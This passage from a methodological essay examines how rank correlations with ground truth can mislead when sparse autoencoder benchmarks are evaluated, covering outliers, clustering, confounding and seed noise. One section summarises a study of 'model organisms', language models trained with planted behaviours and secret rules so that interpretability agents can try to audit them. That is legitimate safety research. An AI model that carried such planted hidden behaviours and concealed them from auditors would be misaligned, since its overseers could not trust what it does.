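| Strength spread × 2.5 | +0.98 | +0.90 | −0.03 | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Firing rate × 0.5 | +0.68 | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.60 | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| Firing rate × 1.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.18 | +1.00 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

Probing on the variant with halved firing rates is close to the invented example. The correlation of +0.68 measures whether probing can tell a perfect SAE from a trained one and a trained one from a broken one. A developer choosing between trained SAEs needs to know whether probing can put them in order, and the correlation across the five trained SAEs is 0.00.

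The correlation for TPP on out-of-sae features instead falls, from +0.90 among the trained SAEs to −0.03 with the extremes included. These tasks are a negative control. The oracle has no latents for the features they test, so it should score near zero even though its GT-MCC is 1. An oracle in last place limits rho over nine SAEs to 0.40, even if the other eight are in the right order. The −0.03 is not evidence that the negative control worked, because among the trained SAEs the score closely followed GT-MCC on features they should not have learned.

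For most other task types on the variants, Chanin gives only full-panel values. A useless benchmark can reach 0.83 on a panel like this. TPP on in-sae features gets +0.75, +0.65 and +0.77 on the variants, compared with +0.18 on the main panel, but these higher values do not show whether TPP orders trained SAEs correctly. The same limitation applies to the correlations of about +0.7 for single-feature probing out-of-sae, which looked like a failed negative control.

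The control with shuffled decoder directions has a further problem. GT-MCC matches decoder directions to true features by best fit, regardless of which latent each direction belongs to, so the shuffled SAE has exactly the same GT-MCC as the intact SAE it came from. On a real SAE, shuffling reduced SCR to about zero, which is the right response to a broken decoder but would count against SCR in a full-panel correlation with GT-MCC. The published numbers are consistent with a tie in GT-MCC. Without ties, rho over nine SAEs moves in steps of 1/60 and cannot round to the +0.64 reported for SCR on the first variant, but a tie in GT-MCC makes that value possible.

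### Outlying systems in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had the same difficulty with systems that were far worse than the rest. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recomputed the results of the 2019 WMT metrics task with and without these outliers. The task used Pearson's $r$ at the time, and WMT had dropped Spearman's coefficient in 2014 because it harshly penalised metrics for reordering systems of nearly equal quality.

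| Languages | Metric | All systems | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, while YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source text. For English to German, YiSi-2's apparent success came from two of the 22 systems. When Mathur and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten of the 22, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system. Outliers can also hurt a metric. YiSi-2 gave one bad Russian system a very high score, and that system alone produced a strong negative correlation. BLEU's correlation for Gujarati improved once a system it had scored too highly was removed.

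To find outliers, they used a measure of distance that the outliers themselves barely affect:

$$z=\frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483\times\text{median}\,|s-\text{median}(s)|}$$

Here $s$ is a system's human rating, and they removed systems with $|z| > 2.5$. They deliberately left the metric's scores out of the rule. When the metric and humans disagree on a system, that is evidence of a fault in the metric, and removing the system would hide the fault.

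The same rule can be applied to the ten average GT-MCC values in the earlier table, which covers five architectures of trained SAEs at two L0 levels. Only the two values for standard SAEs are outliers, with $z$ at −3.6 and −3.1. Leaving out the controls and the oracle may therefore not be enough to remove the easy comparisons from Chanin's panel.

Mathur and colleagues recommended removing outliers and also examined how often metrics and humans agree about pairs of systems. WMT later moved to pairwise accuracy. Like a rank correlation, this keeps one distant system from dominating the score, but it still includes the easy comparisons. In the nine-SAE example, 26 of the 36 pairs include the oracle or a broken SAE. A benchmark that orders those pairs correctly and the other ten at random has an expected accuracy of 31/36, or 0.86.

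### Whether controls belong in the coefficient

Broken SAEs and an oracle are useful on a panel because they test a benchmark in ways that trained SAEs can't. A correlation over only trained SAEs cannot show whether a benchmark scores random weights as highly as learned ones, which is why Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines. Failed training runs and software bugs also produce bad SAEs, and a benchmark should catch them. The oracle tests the top of the scale, which no trained SAE reaches. Chanin needed it to find that SCR scores 11 trained SAEs higher than a perfect one.

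The argument against including the broken controls in rho is that their number is arbitrary. People don't choose among SAEs of which a third are broken, and adding more broken ones raises the coefficient of almost any benchmark. All three of Chanin's controls derive from a single JumpReLU SAE, so they aren't three separate tests. The ground truth may also be wrong about a control, as the shuffled decoder shows.

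There is a much stronger case for running controls than for combining their results with everything else. SCR clearly fails by misplacing the oracle, but the correlation on the main panel hides this failure, since rho is +0.64 with the extremes and +0.65 without them.

### Similar SAEs and restriction of range

Even without the extremes, rho can depend on how different the trained SAEs are. Chanin computed rho between pairs of SAEBench scores on two panels of four SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b. One panel contained the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs from the training test, and its average rho was +0.44. The other contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used. Its average rho was +0.08, and the rho between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when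 they are obviously different.

Statisticians call the likely mechanism restriction of range. A benchmark score depends partly on true quality and partly on other things, including noise. If the SAEs on a panel become more alike in quality, the first part varies less, but the second part varies as much as before. For a linear relation with errors of constant size, a correlation of $r$ on a wide panel becomes

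$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of true quality on the narrow panel divided by that on the wide one. If $r$ is 0.8 and the SAEs are only a third as spread out, $r'$ is 0.41. The benchmark makes errors of the same size in both cases. Agreement between two imperfect benchmarks falls even faster, from 0.8 to 0.31 in the same situation, because both contain errors. The formula is for Pearson's coefficient, but rho behaves similarly.

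A correlation from a panel that spans five architectures will therefore overstate how well the benchmark handles two settings of one architecture.

Chanin's two averages differ in the direction that restriction of range predicts, but four SAEs are too few to establish much. If all the benchmarks agreed on which of four SAEs was worst and ordered the other three at random, their average rho would be 0.6, higher than the +0.44 on the varied panel. One conspicuous SAE could therefore account for all the agreement on that panel. The average covers 435 pairs of scores, but every pair uses the same four SAEs, and many of the scores are versions of one benchmark with a different $k$ or $N$.

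The +0.08 is just as ambiguous, because the benchmarks may fail to detect real differences or the four Matryoshka SAEs may be about equally good. The panels also differ in training length, with the varied SAEs trained for five times as many tokens, and in the number of scores. Chanin kept only scores that differed between SAEs by at least as much as they jittered between checkpoints, which left 30 on one panel and 17 on the other.

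Mathur and colleagues show how unstable correlations are on panels of four. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 over the top four, although the two panels shared three systems. They found the same instability at every level of quality when they moved a window of fixed size through the ranking. Correlation did not consistently decline towards the top, although the organisers of the 2019 task had suspected that metrics fail on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues attribute at least part of the instability to small samples of closely matched systems.

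### Architectures as clusters

The main panel is larger, but its 35 trained SAEs form a grid of five architectures and seven L0 levels. SAEs of the same architecture tend to resemble one another in quality and benchmark score, so the panel provides fewer than 35 independent pieces of evidence.

In the earlier table, standard SAEs have a GT-MCC of about 0.6, Matching Pursuit SAEs just under 0.7, and the other three architectures between 0.74 and 0.79. Assume for simplicity that the scores of these three groups do not overlap. A benchmark that ranked standard SAEs last and Matching Pursuit SAEs just above them, but ordered the SAEs within each group at random, would have an expected rho of 0.77. That is higher than SCR's rho at $N=10$ and within the range for probing. But the benchmark would not help in choosing between BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, or in choosing an L0.

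Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, describe how the two levels combine. For large clusters, the overall coefficient is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{total}}\approx\rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{I_xI_y}+\rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-I_x)(1-I_y)}$$

The between-cluster coefficient compares the clusters' medians, and the within-cluster coefficient compares members of the same cluster. The rank intraclass correlations $I_x$ and $I_y$ measure how closely members of a cluster resemble each other on each variable. If both are 0.8, the overall rho is 0.8 times the between-cluster value plus 0.2 times the within-cluster value.

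Suppose the benchmark orders the architectures well ($\rho_{\text{between}}=0.9$) but tends to order the SAEs within each architecture backwards ($\rho_{\text{within}}=-0.4$). The overall correlation is then 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64, which is fairly high but would mislead anyone tuning an SAE. The two levels can also almost cancel out. In one simulation by Tu and colleagues, a between-cluster rho of 0.79 and a within-cluster rho of −0.68 gave an overall correlation of 0.05.

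These formulas cannot make up for having only five architectures. The between-cluster coefficient would rest on five medians, so it is as uncertain as any other rho from five SAEs. The within-cluster coefficient is more reliable. Tu and colleagues found that their estimate of it had very little bias in simulations with only 10 or 20 clusters, although those clusters had 100 members each and an architecture here has seven. For the total coefficient, resampling whole architectures would give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

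### L0 as a common cause

Within one architecture, the seven SAEs differ only in L0 and in random variation from training. A higher L0 can change a benchmark score directly, because it gives a probe more active latents to use or an ablation more to remove. It also changes the ground truth, since GT-MCC tends to rise gently with L0 while GT-F1 mostly falls. L0 is therefore a common cause of score and quality, so the two can be correlated even if the benchmark doesn't respond to quality.

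A score that rose with L0 and tracked nothing else would tend to correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. TPP with 500 latents zeroed (+0.60 and −0.49) and single-feature probing at $k=16$ (+0.49 and −0.22) both show this pattern. Probing for combinations of in-sae features correlates positively with both measures (+0.87 and +0.51), which L0 alone would be unlikely to produce, so this result is the stronger evidence that probing tracks quality. Chanin's rule that agreement with either measure is enough makes the problem worse, because a score could pass on GT-MCC just by rising with L0, or on GT-F1 just by falling with it.

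Several calculations could separate these effects:

- Rho within each architecture, with $n=7$, removes the differences between architectures. Each value would have to reach 0.786 to be significant, but the average of the five would have a standard error of only about 0.18 if there were no association. It would not remove the effect of L0, which is nearly the only thing that varies.
- Rho across architectures at each L0 level, with $n=5$, holds L0 fixed. Averaging the seven values helps less than it seems to, because the same five architectures appear every time.
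- A partial rank correlation uses all 35 SAEs and removes the part of the association that L0 can account for.

If $s$ is the score, $q$ the true quality and $L$ the L0, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{sq\cdot L}=\frac{\rho_{sq}-\rho_{sL}\,\rho_{qL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sL}^2)(1-\rho_{qL}^2)}}$$

With invented correlations of 0.6 between score and quality, 0.7 between score and L0, and 0.6 between quality and L0, the partial correlation is 0.32, about half the original. This version assumes that the effects of L0 run in one direction. The GT-F1 of Matryoshka SAEs rises and then falls as L0 increases, so treating the seven L0 levels as categories would be safer. Architecture can be included in the same way, since Tu and colleagues show that their within-cluster coefficient is a partial Spearman correlation with the clusters as covariates.

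Controlling for L0 can also remove a real improvement from the comparison. If a higher L0 leads training to better decoder directions, a benchmark should get credit for detecting that. A developer comparing architectures at equal L0 needs the partial correlation, while one choosing an L0 needs the ordinary correlation. Chanin's published correlations pool all the architectures and L0 levels, but the scores needed for these calculations already exist for the 35 SAEs.

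### Subtracting family means

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows how such a correction works in interpretability research, and how it can fall short. Wang and colleagues examined 19 model organisms, which are language models with planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*. The models came from three families. One family gave false advice about baking cakes, one kept mentioning Italian food, and one kept bringing up submarines. Each family contained five or seven models made with different training recipes.

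They wanted to know whether the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, works better on models that have kept more of their general ability. Some behaviours are easier to detect than others, so the model families differ for reasons unrelated to that question. They therefore subtracted each family's mean from the ability scores and from the logit lens results, and computed rho over all 19 models. The logit lens's success had a rho of +0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and +0.61 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

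The training recipe explains much of this. Nine models came from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another, and ten from ordinary fine-tuning on examples. After the subtraction, a preference-trained model had the higher MMLU score in 90% of comparisons with a fine-tuned one, and the better logit-lens result in 96%. Those two gaps alone would produce a rho of about 0.55, calculated here from the published percentages. Partialling out the recipe leaves a correlation of roughly 0.48 for MMLU, which is borderline for 19 models, and 0.19 for MT-Bench. Subtracting family means removed the clustering by family but left the clustering by recipe, just as subtracting architecture means would leave the clustering by L0.

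A larger analysis in the same paper showed a hidden common cause more directly. It covered 80 models, each trained to follow a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean for each level of rule complexity, more capable models still seemed easier to investigate, with correlations of +0.26 to +0.42 for every investigating AI agent. But one agent used no interpretability tool and saw only ten of a model's decisions, all of which followed the rule correctly. The model's general ability could not have affected that agent's success, yet the correlation was just as strong.

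The explanation was that some rules that looked complex were in fact simple, for instance because both branches of a decision led to the same answer. Simple rules were easier to discover and did less damage to the model during training. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for how well a single attribute of the car could reproduce the rule, none of the correlations with general ability remained significant.

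## What a single seed hides

Even on a fixed panel, rho depends on random choices. Rerunning a benchmark, drawing new test tasks or retraining the SAEs will change the scores somewhat, and possibly the ranking. This noise usually pulls a correlation toward zero, so a weak rho can come from a benchmark that measures the wrong thing or from one whose scores are too noisy.

### Rerunning a benchmark on the same SAE

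Chanin got these results from five evaluation seeds on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2b, with about 65,000 latents:

| Benchmark | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
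| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | about 0.04 |

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, makes TPP look noisier than it is because TPP scores are close to zero when $N$ is small. The standard deviation of SCR at $N=500$ is about twice that of TPP at $N=10$. The stability of a ranking depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between SAEs, which the coefficient of variation does not measure.

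The last column gives the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs when the benchmark is run once on each. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. Since $s$ is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is therefore 2.776 × √2 × $s$, or 3.93 $s$. For TPP at $N=10$, this is larger than the score.

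Averaging $S$ seeds per SAE lowers the threshold to

$$|\Delta|^*_S=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

For three seeds this gives 2.776 × 0.816, or about 2.3 $s$, and for five seeds 2.306 × 0.632, or about 1.5 $s$. Chanin states 1.6 $s$ and 1.0 $s$, the values that result without the √2. Anyone using those figures would accept some differences that are too small. The corrected five-seed value also assumes that $s$ is re-estimated from the ten new runs. If $s$ still comes from the original five runs, the degrees of freedom stay at four and the threshold is about 1.8 $s$.

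These thresholds also don't transfer well between SAEs. Chanin ran the same test on three other published SAEs and describes the noise as varying by up to a factor of about two, but for some scores it varied much more. The standard deviation of SCR at $N=500$ was 0.060 on an SAE for GPT-2 small and 0.007 on one for Llama-3.1-8B.

### New tasks for the same SAEs

On synthetic data, the task-generation seed determines which features the tests cover. With the controls and the oracle included, the rho between SCR at $N=10$ and GT-MCC was +0.79 on one seed but averaged +0.64 over three. If both values cover the same 39 SAEs, the other two seeds must average (3 × 0.64 − 0.79)/2, or about +0.57. For GT-F1, rho was +0.70 on the first seed, and the same arithmetic gives an average of about +0.42 on the other two.

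The first seed produced nine tasks, the fewest of any seed, and none in which both the target and the spurious feature took the form "either of two features". The other seeds each produced three tasks of this form. SCR may rank SAEs less well on tasks of this form, or the first seed's nine tasks may just have been favourable.

This matters for Chanin's test of the batch size used to train SCR's internal probe, because all four results come from that first seed:

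| Batch size | Rho with GT-MCC | Rho with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 | +0.65 |
| 16 (default) | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| 32 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
| 64 | +0.54 | +0.49 |

Chanin concludes that the default batch size of 16 maximises both correlations. But keeping the default and changing the seed lowers rho to about 0.57 on average, nearly as far as keeping the seed and raising the batch size to 64. All four batch sizes were tested on the same tasks and SAEs, and 64 did give a lower correlation on those tasks, but whether it would on others is unknown. The lead of 16 over 8 and 32 is small enough that a new seed could easily reverse it. Running all four batch sizes on all three seeds would resolve most of this uncertainty.

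Some SCR results are less sensitive to the choice of seed. At $N=500$, rho over the 35 trained SAEs was −0.61 on the first seed and −0.64 on average.

### Retraining the SAE

Retraining an SAE can change both its true quality and its benchmark score. This variation is noise when comparing training settings, but it is not measurement error when a panel's benchmark scores and true qualities describe the same trained SAEs.

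Chanin measured this with the four Matryoshka recipes described earlier, which vary the number of nested subsets per training step. Each recipe had three training seeds, and each of the 12 SAEs contributed nine checkpoints after a warm-up period, giving 108 values of every score. Chanin then split the variance of each score into differences between recipe averages, differences between seeds of the same recipe, and changes between checkpoints within a run.

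| Score | Recipe | Seed | Checkpoint | F ratio | Average rho between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | very large | +1.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 | +0.67 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 | +0.67 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 | +0.20 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 | +0.67 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 | −0.20 |
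| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

Chanin treats a recipe share above 0.20 as clear evidence that recipes differ. Only seven of 34 scores met this criterion: four related to reconstruction, sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. In simulations of pure noise, a share that high appeared less than once in a thousand trials.

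Those simulations treated all 108 values as independent, but the nine checkpoints of one run are not. A seed that raises all nine also raises the recipe's average. If the recipes were identical and all the variation came from training seeds, the average of three seeds would have a third of the variance of a single seed. The recipe share would then be around 0.25, which is above the criterion.

A fairer test treats each trained SAE as one observation. The F ratio in the table, calculated here from Chanin's shares, is three times the recipe share divided by the seed share. It should be near 1 if the recipes do not differ, and with 12 SAEs it must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The two sae-probes scores still pass easily. RAVEL's disentanglement score fails, with a p-value of about 0.10, which is consistent with its low agreement between seeds. Autointerp narrowly passes, although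 it is only weak evidence under Chanin's criterion. With 34 scores to test, one or two would pass by chance.

TPP at $N=500$ also passes, and its rankings of the recipes agreed closely between seeds, with an average rho of +0.87. But its score falls as training continues, so the measure is reproducible but does not track quality.

Nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at $N=10$, sparse probing at $k=1$ and sae-probes at $k=16$, ranked a different recipe first with each of the three seeds. If the top recipe were chosen at random from the four for each seed, all three would differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 0.38. About 13 of the 34 scores would then show this pattern by chance, so nine is no evidence of anything worse than noise, as Chanin acknowledges. Still, a developer who trains each recipe once and relies on one of these nine scores risks choosing a recipe that would not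 rank first with another seed.

Even the scores with a consistent winner did not all have the same one. Two subsets per step always did better on sae-probes at $k=5$, while one subset per step always did better on explained variance.

Stable reconstruction scores are also weak evidence that the SAEs learned the same things. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged after limited training while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. The paper also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. The same caution applies to the last column above, because three seeds make three pairs and each seed belongs to two of them.

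### How noise shrinks a correlation

The effect of noise on a correlation follows from a short calculation. Let a benchmark score be $x=t+e$, where $t$ is the value the SAE would get on average over many seeds and $e$ is noise. Likewise, let measured quality be $y=u+f$. The reliability of $x$ is the share of its variance that comes from $t$:

$$R_x=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

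If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, they add nothing to the covariance, so $\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=\operatorname{Cov}(t,u)$. But they do increase the variances, to $\operatorname{Var}(t)/R_x$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u)/R_y$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r_{xy}=r_{tu}\sqrt{R_xR_y}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.6 and the ground truth has a reliability of 0.95, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.95), or about 0.60.

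A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for a poor score. On Chanin's panel of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the spread between SAEs was 1.1 to 1.6 times the jitter from checkpoint to checkpoint for TPP at $N=5$, 10 and 500. Squaring those ratios and taking signal variance as a share of total variance gives reliabilities of roughly 0.55 to 0.72. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for autointerp and 0.97 for sae-probes. These four SAEs were very different, so the reliabilities would be lower on a panel of similar SAEs.

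The ground truth on synthetic data is much more reliable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds at every L0 level, and for most SAEs the spread in true quality was too small to see in their plots. The ranking can still depend on the seed when the panel includes SAEs of nearly equal quality. At an L0 of 25, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have the same average GT-F1 to three decimals, so tiny differences between seeds could decide which ranks higher.

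Averaging a score over $K$ seeds divides its noise variance by $K$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$R_K=\frac{K R_1}{1+(K-1)R_1}$$

With three seeds, a reliability of 0.6 rises to 1.8/2.2, or 0.82, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Five seeds would raise the correlation to 0.73, and unlimited seeds to only 0.78, because the small error in the ground truth remains.

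This benefit requires averaging the scores before computing the correlation. Computing a correlation for each seed and then averaging the three results only gives a steadier estimate of 0.60, because each correlation still contains the full noise. Chanin averages the correlations, so the published values describe a benchmark run with one set of tasks, which suits a developer who will run it once. A benchmark that averaged scores over three sets of tasks would probably correlate more strongly with quality than the published values indicate.

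The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation but approximate for Spearman's, because noise does not affect ranks linearly. The difference is slight for jointly normal data. A true rho of 0.8 falls to 0.596 with one seed (the formula gives 0.604) and to 0.700 with three (the formula gives 0.705).

Reliability measured as a share of variance can be badly misleading on a panel that includes broken SAEs. Suppose five trained SAEs have true scores between 0.80 and 0.81, a broken one has 0.20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The broken SAE accounts for nearly all the variance, so the reliability is 0.99, yet the measured order of the other five is almost random. For a rank correlation, the average rho between rankings from different seeds is a better guide to reliability.

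Although TPP is noisy on real SAEs, attenuation from noise does not explain its rho of −0.03 with GT-MCC at $N=10$ on the main synthetic panel, as far as this panel can show. The same TPP scores have a rho of −0.69 with GT-F1. An observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability in magnitude, so TPP's reliability must be at least about 0.69², or 0.48. Noise in TPP can therefore have shrunk the correlation with GT-MCC to no less than 0.69 of its true size, and correcting for that much shrinkage gives only −0.03/0.69, or −0.04. Independent noise also can't reverse a correlation's sign, so it cannot account for SCR's negative correlation at $N=500$.

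More seeds do not make up for a small panel, because they leave the uncertainty from the choice of SAEs untouched.

### Dividing the noise back out

If noise multiplies a correlation by $\sqrt{R_xR_y}$, dividing by the same factor recovers the true value. Charles Spearman proposed this correction, called disattenuation, in 1904. But the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and dividing by an estimate close to zero gives absurd results.

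Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show how often this can happen. They correlated two scores of how difficult a training image is for a neural network, separately within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. Each class had about 500 images, and each score was an average over two training seeds. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

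Li and Ni prove that even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated on different seeds, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite over the cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. The squared correction contains the factor $1/\hat R_x$, where $\hat R_x$ is the estimated reliability. If the probability density of $\hat R_x$ stays above some positive constant near zero, the average of the factor is at least a constant times $\int_0^\delta dt/t$, which is infinite. Separate seeds make the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be close to zero. In practice the problem shrinks quickly as the number of units grows or reliability improves, but SAE panels are small.

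Their alternative, a gated correction, first applies an F test to each reliability and returns the uncorrected correlation if either is not clearly above zero. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, so it tends to correct too little. It also limits the result to between −1 and 1.

Suppose 35 SAEs with three seeds each gave reliability estimates of 0.82 and 0.95 in the earlier example. The upper bound for the first would be about 0.88, and the method would correct the observed 0.71 to roughly 0.77, a little below the true 0.8. For SCR at $N=10$ on the Matryoshka recipes, the method would give no corrected value, because an F ratio of 0.6 implies an estimated reliability of 1 − 1/0.6, or −0.67, for the average of three seeds, and Spearman's correction would need the square root of a negative number.

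The gated correction usually declines to correct when data are scarce. In simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2 for three-seed averages, it declined in 87% of runs and was about as accurate as leaving the correlation uncorrected. With 20 units it declined in 94% of runs. With 500 units it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. On an SAE panel of ordinary size, the correction is therefore useful mainly as a safeguard, and an unreliable score is better handled by reducing the noise before computing the correlation.

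### Errors shared by the score and the truth

The attenuation formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If they have a correlation of $r_{ef}$, the observed correlation gains a second term:

$$r_{xy}=r_{tu}\sqrt{R_xR_y}+r_{ef}\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}$$

A positive $r_{ef}$ can make a benchmark look better than it is. Li and Ni found an error correlation of +0.28 between their two difficulty scores when both came from the same training run. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, that would add only 0.04 to the observed correlation, because a reliable ground truth contains little error. With two reliabilities of 0.6, it would add 0.11. To avoid this, they took the two scores from different seeds. On 50,000 images, this gave a correlation of 0.64, which the gated method corrected to 0.88.

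For SAEs, the risk depends on which ground truth is used and what question is asked. GT-MCC depends only on the decoder's directions, so it has no sampling error. GT-F1 counts firings on a sample of vectors, so its errors could match the benchmark's if both used the same sample. Using separate samples takes almost no extra time, since the synthetic generator produces about 300,000 vectors per second. If the question is which recipe is best, the benchmark score and the ground truth should come from different training seeds, because the luck of one training run affects both the score and the quality of the resulting SAE.

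*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studies the same problem in online retail. Companies want to know how a website change affects outcomes that take a long time to measure, such as a customer's lifetime value, so they use faster measures as proxies. They choose a proxy by checking how well its effects matched those on the slow outcome in past experiments. They estimate both effects from the same customers, so the estimates share sampling error.

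Provenzano split the customers in each of 262 archived experiments into random halves, using one half to make a decision and the other to measure its reward. The standard, uncorrected way of choosing proxies had a reward of 0.249 on this test. Using the same customers for both steps more than doubled its apparent reward, to 0.562.

Subtracting an estimate of the shared error can make a ranking of proxies worse. In an example of Provenzano's, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the slow outcome and a shared-error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error leaves the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, but the gap shrinks to 0.2 while the random error stays the same. Getting the order right as often as before the subtraction would take 16 times as many experiments.

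This depends on the better proxy also having the larger shared error. That was broadly true in the archive, where ranking the 69 candidate proxies by quality and by shared error gave a rho of 0.65. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs correctly, and a method that removed all the shared error ordered 64% correctly. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60%. Nobody has shown that better SAE benchmarks share more error with the ground truth, so we can't assume that shared error would improve the ordering there. Separate samples prevent the problem without subtraction.

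### Automated interpretation

Autointerp has no ground-truth correlation, but Chanin's reruns suggest that it is reliable, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5%. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion, mostly because they examine individual latents instead of the average over an SAE.

They scored SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the reliability of the detection score, which closely resembles SAEBench's autointerp. A value of 1 means the differences between latents stayed the same after the change.

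| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a description barely changes the scores, but a new random draw of example texts from the same collection changes them almost completely. Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested. For simulation, in which the judge predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token, reliability under a new draw was slightly below zero in both models. Low reliability across text collections is harder to interpret, because a latent might really be clearer on encyclopedia articles than on computer code. But they also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is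 weak.

The two sets of results are compatible because individual scores can be very noisy while their average varies little. If an average over 1,000 randomly drawn latents has a standard deviation of 0.004, a single latent's score has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

For the same reason, the main claim of van der Ben and colleagues, that choices in the procedure cause more variance than the SAE's architecture, is less worrying for rankings of whole SAEs than it sounds. On Pythia-160M, the draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in individual latents' simulation scores, and architecture for less than 7%. Averaging over hundreds of latents largely cancels the noise from the draw, as long as that noise is independent from latent to latent, but it does not cancel a difference between architectures.

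A change in the text collection can shift the scores of all latents together, so averaging over latents does not remove the shift. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections. If every SAE on a panel is scored on the same texts and shifts by the same amount, the ranks, and therefore rho, stay the same. If the scores come from different papers, the shifts can differ between SAEs and hide the small differences between architectures. The largest difference between architectures that van der Ben and colleagues found on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation. The same two architectures practically tied on another of the four scores.

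The noise is most harmful when someone uses the scores to select latents, for example to steer a model. For detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw of texts overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another draw about as much as two random selections would.

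## How to report the correlation and its uncertainty

A published rho is useful only if readers can tell which SAEs it represents and how much it might have differed with another sample of SAEs. Much of this depends on decisions the researcher makes before calculating anything.

### Decisions to make first

The first decision is which population the panel represents. Chanin's main panel could represent SAEs from those five architectures with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 15 to 45, in which case the architectures are fixed and only the individual SAEs vary. If the claim extends to architectures that nobody has designed yet, as developers of new architectures need it to, the five architectures are also a sample and the interval has to be wider.

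The researcher should then write down the panel, the benchmark's settings, the ground-truth score used to judge the benchmark, and the rho that would count as success. The settings matter because in Chanin's audit, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC changes sign between $N=10$ and $N=500$, so a researcher who chose $N$ after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

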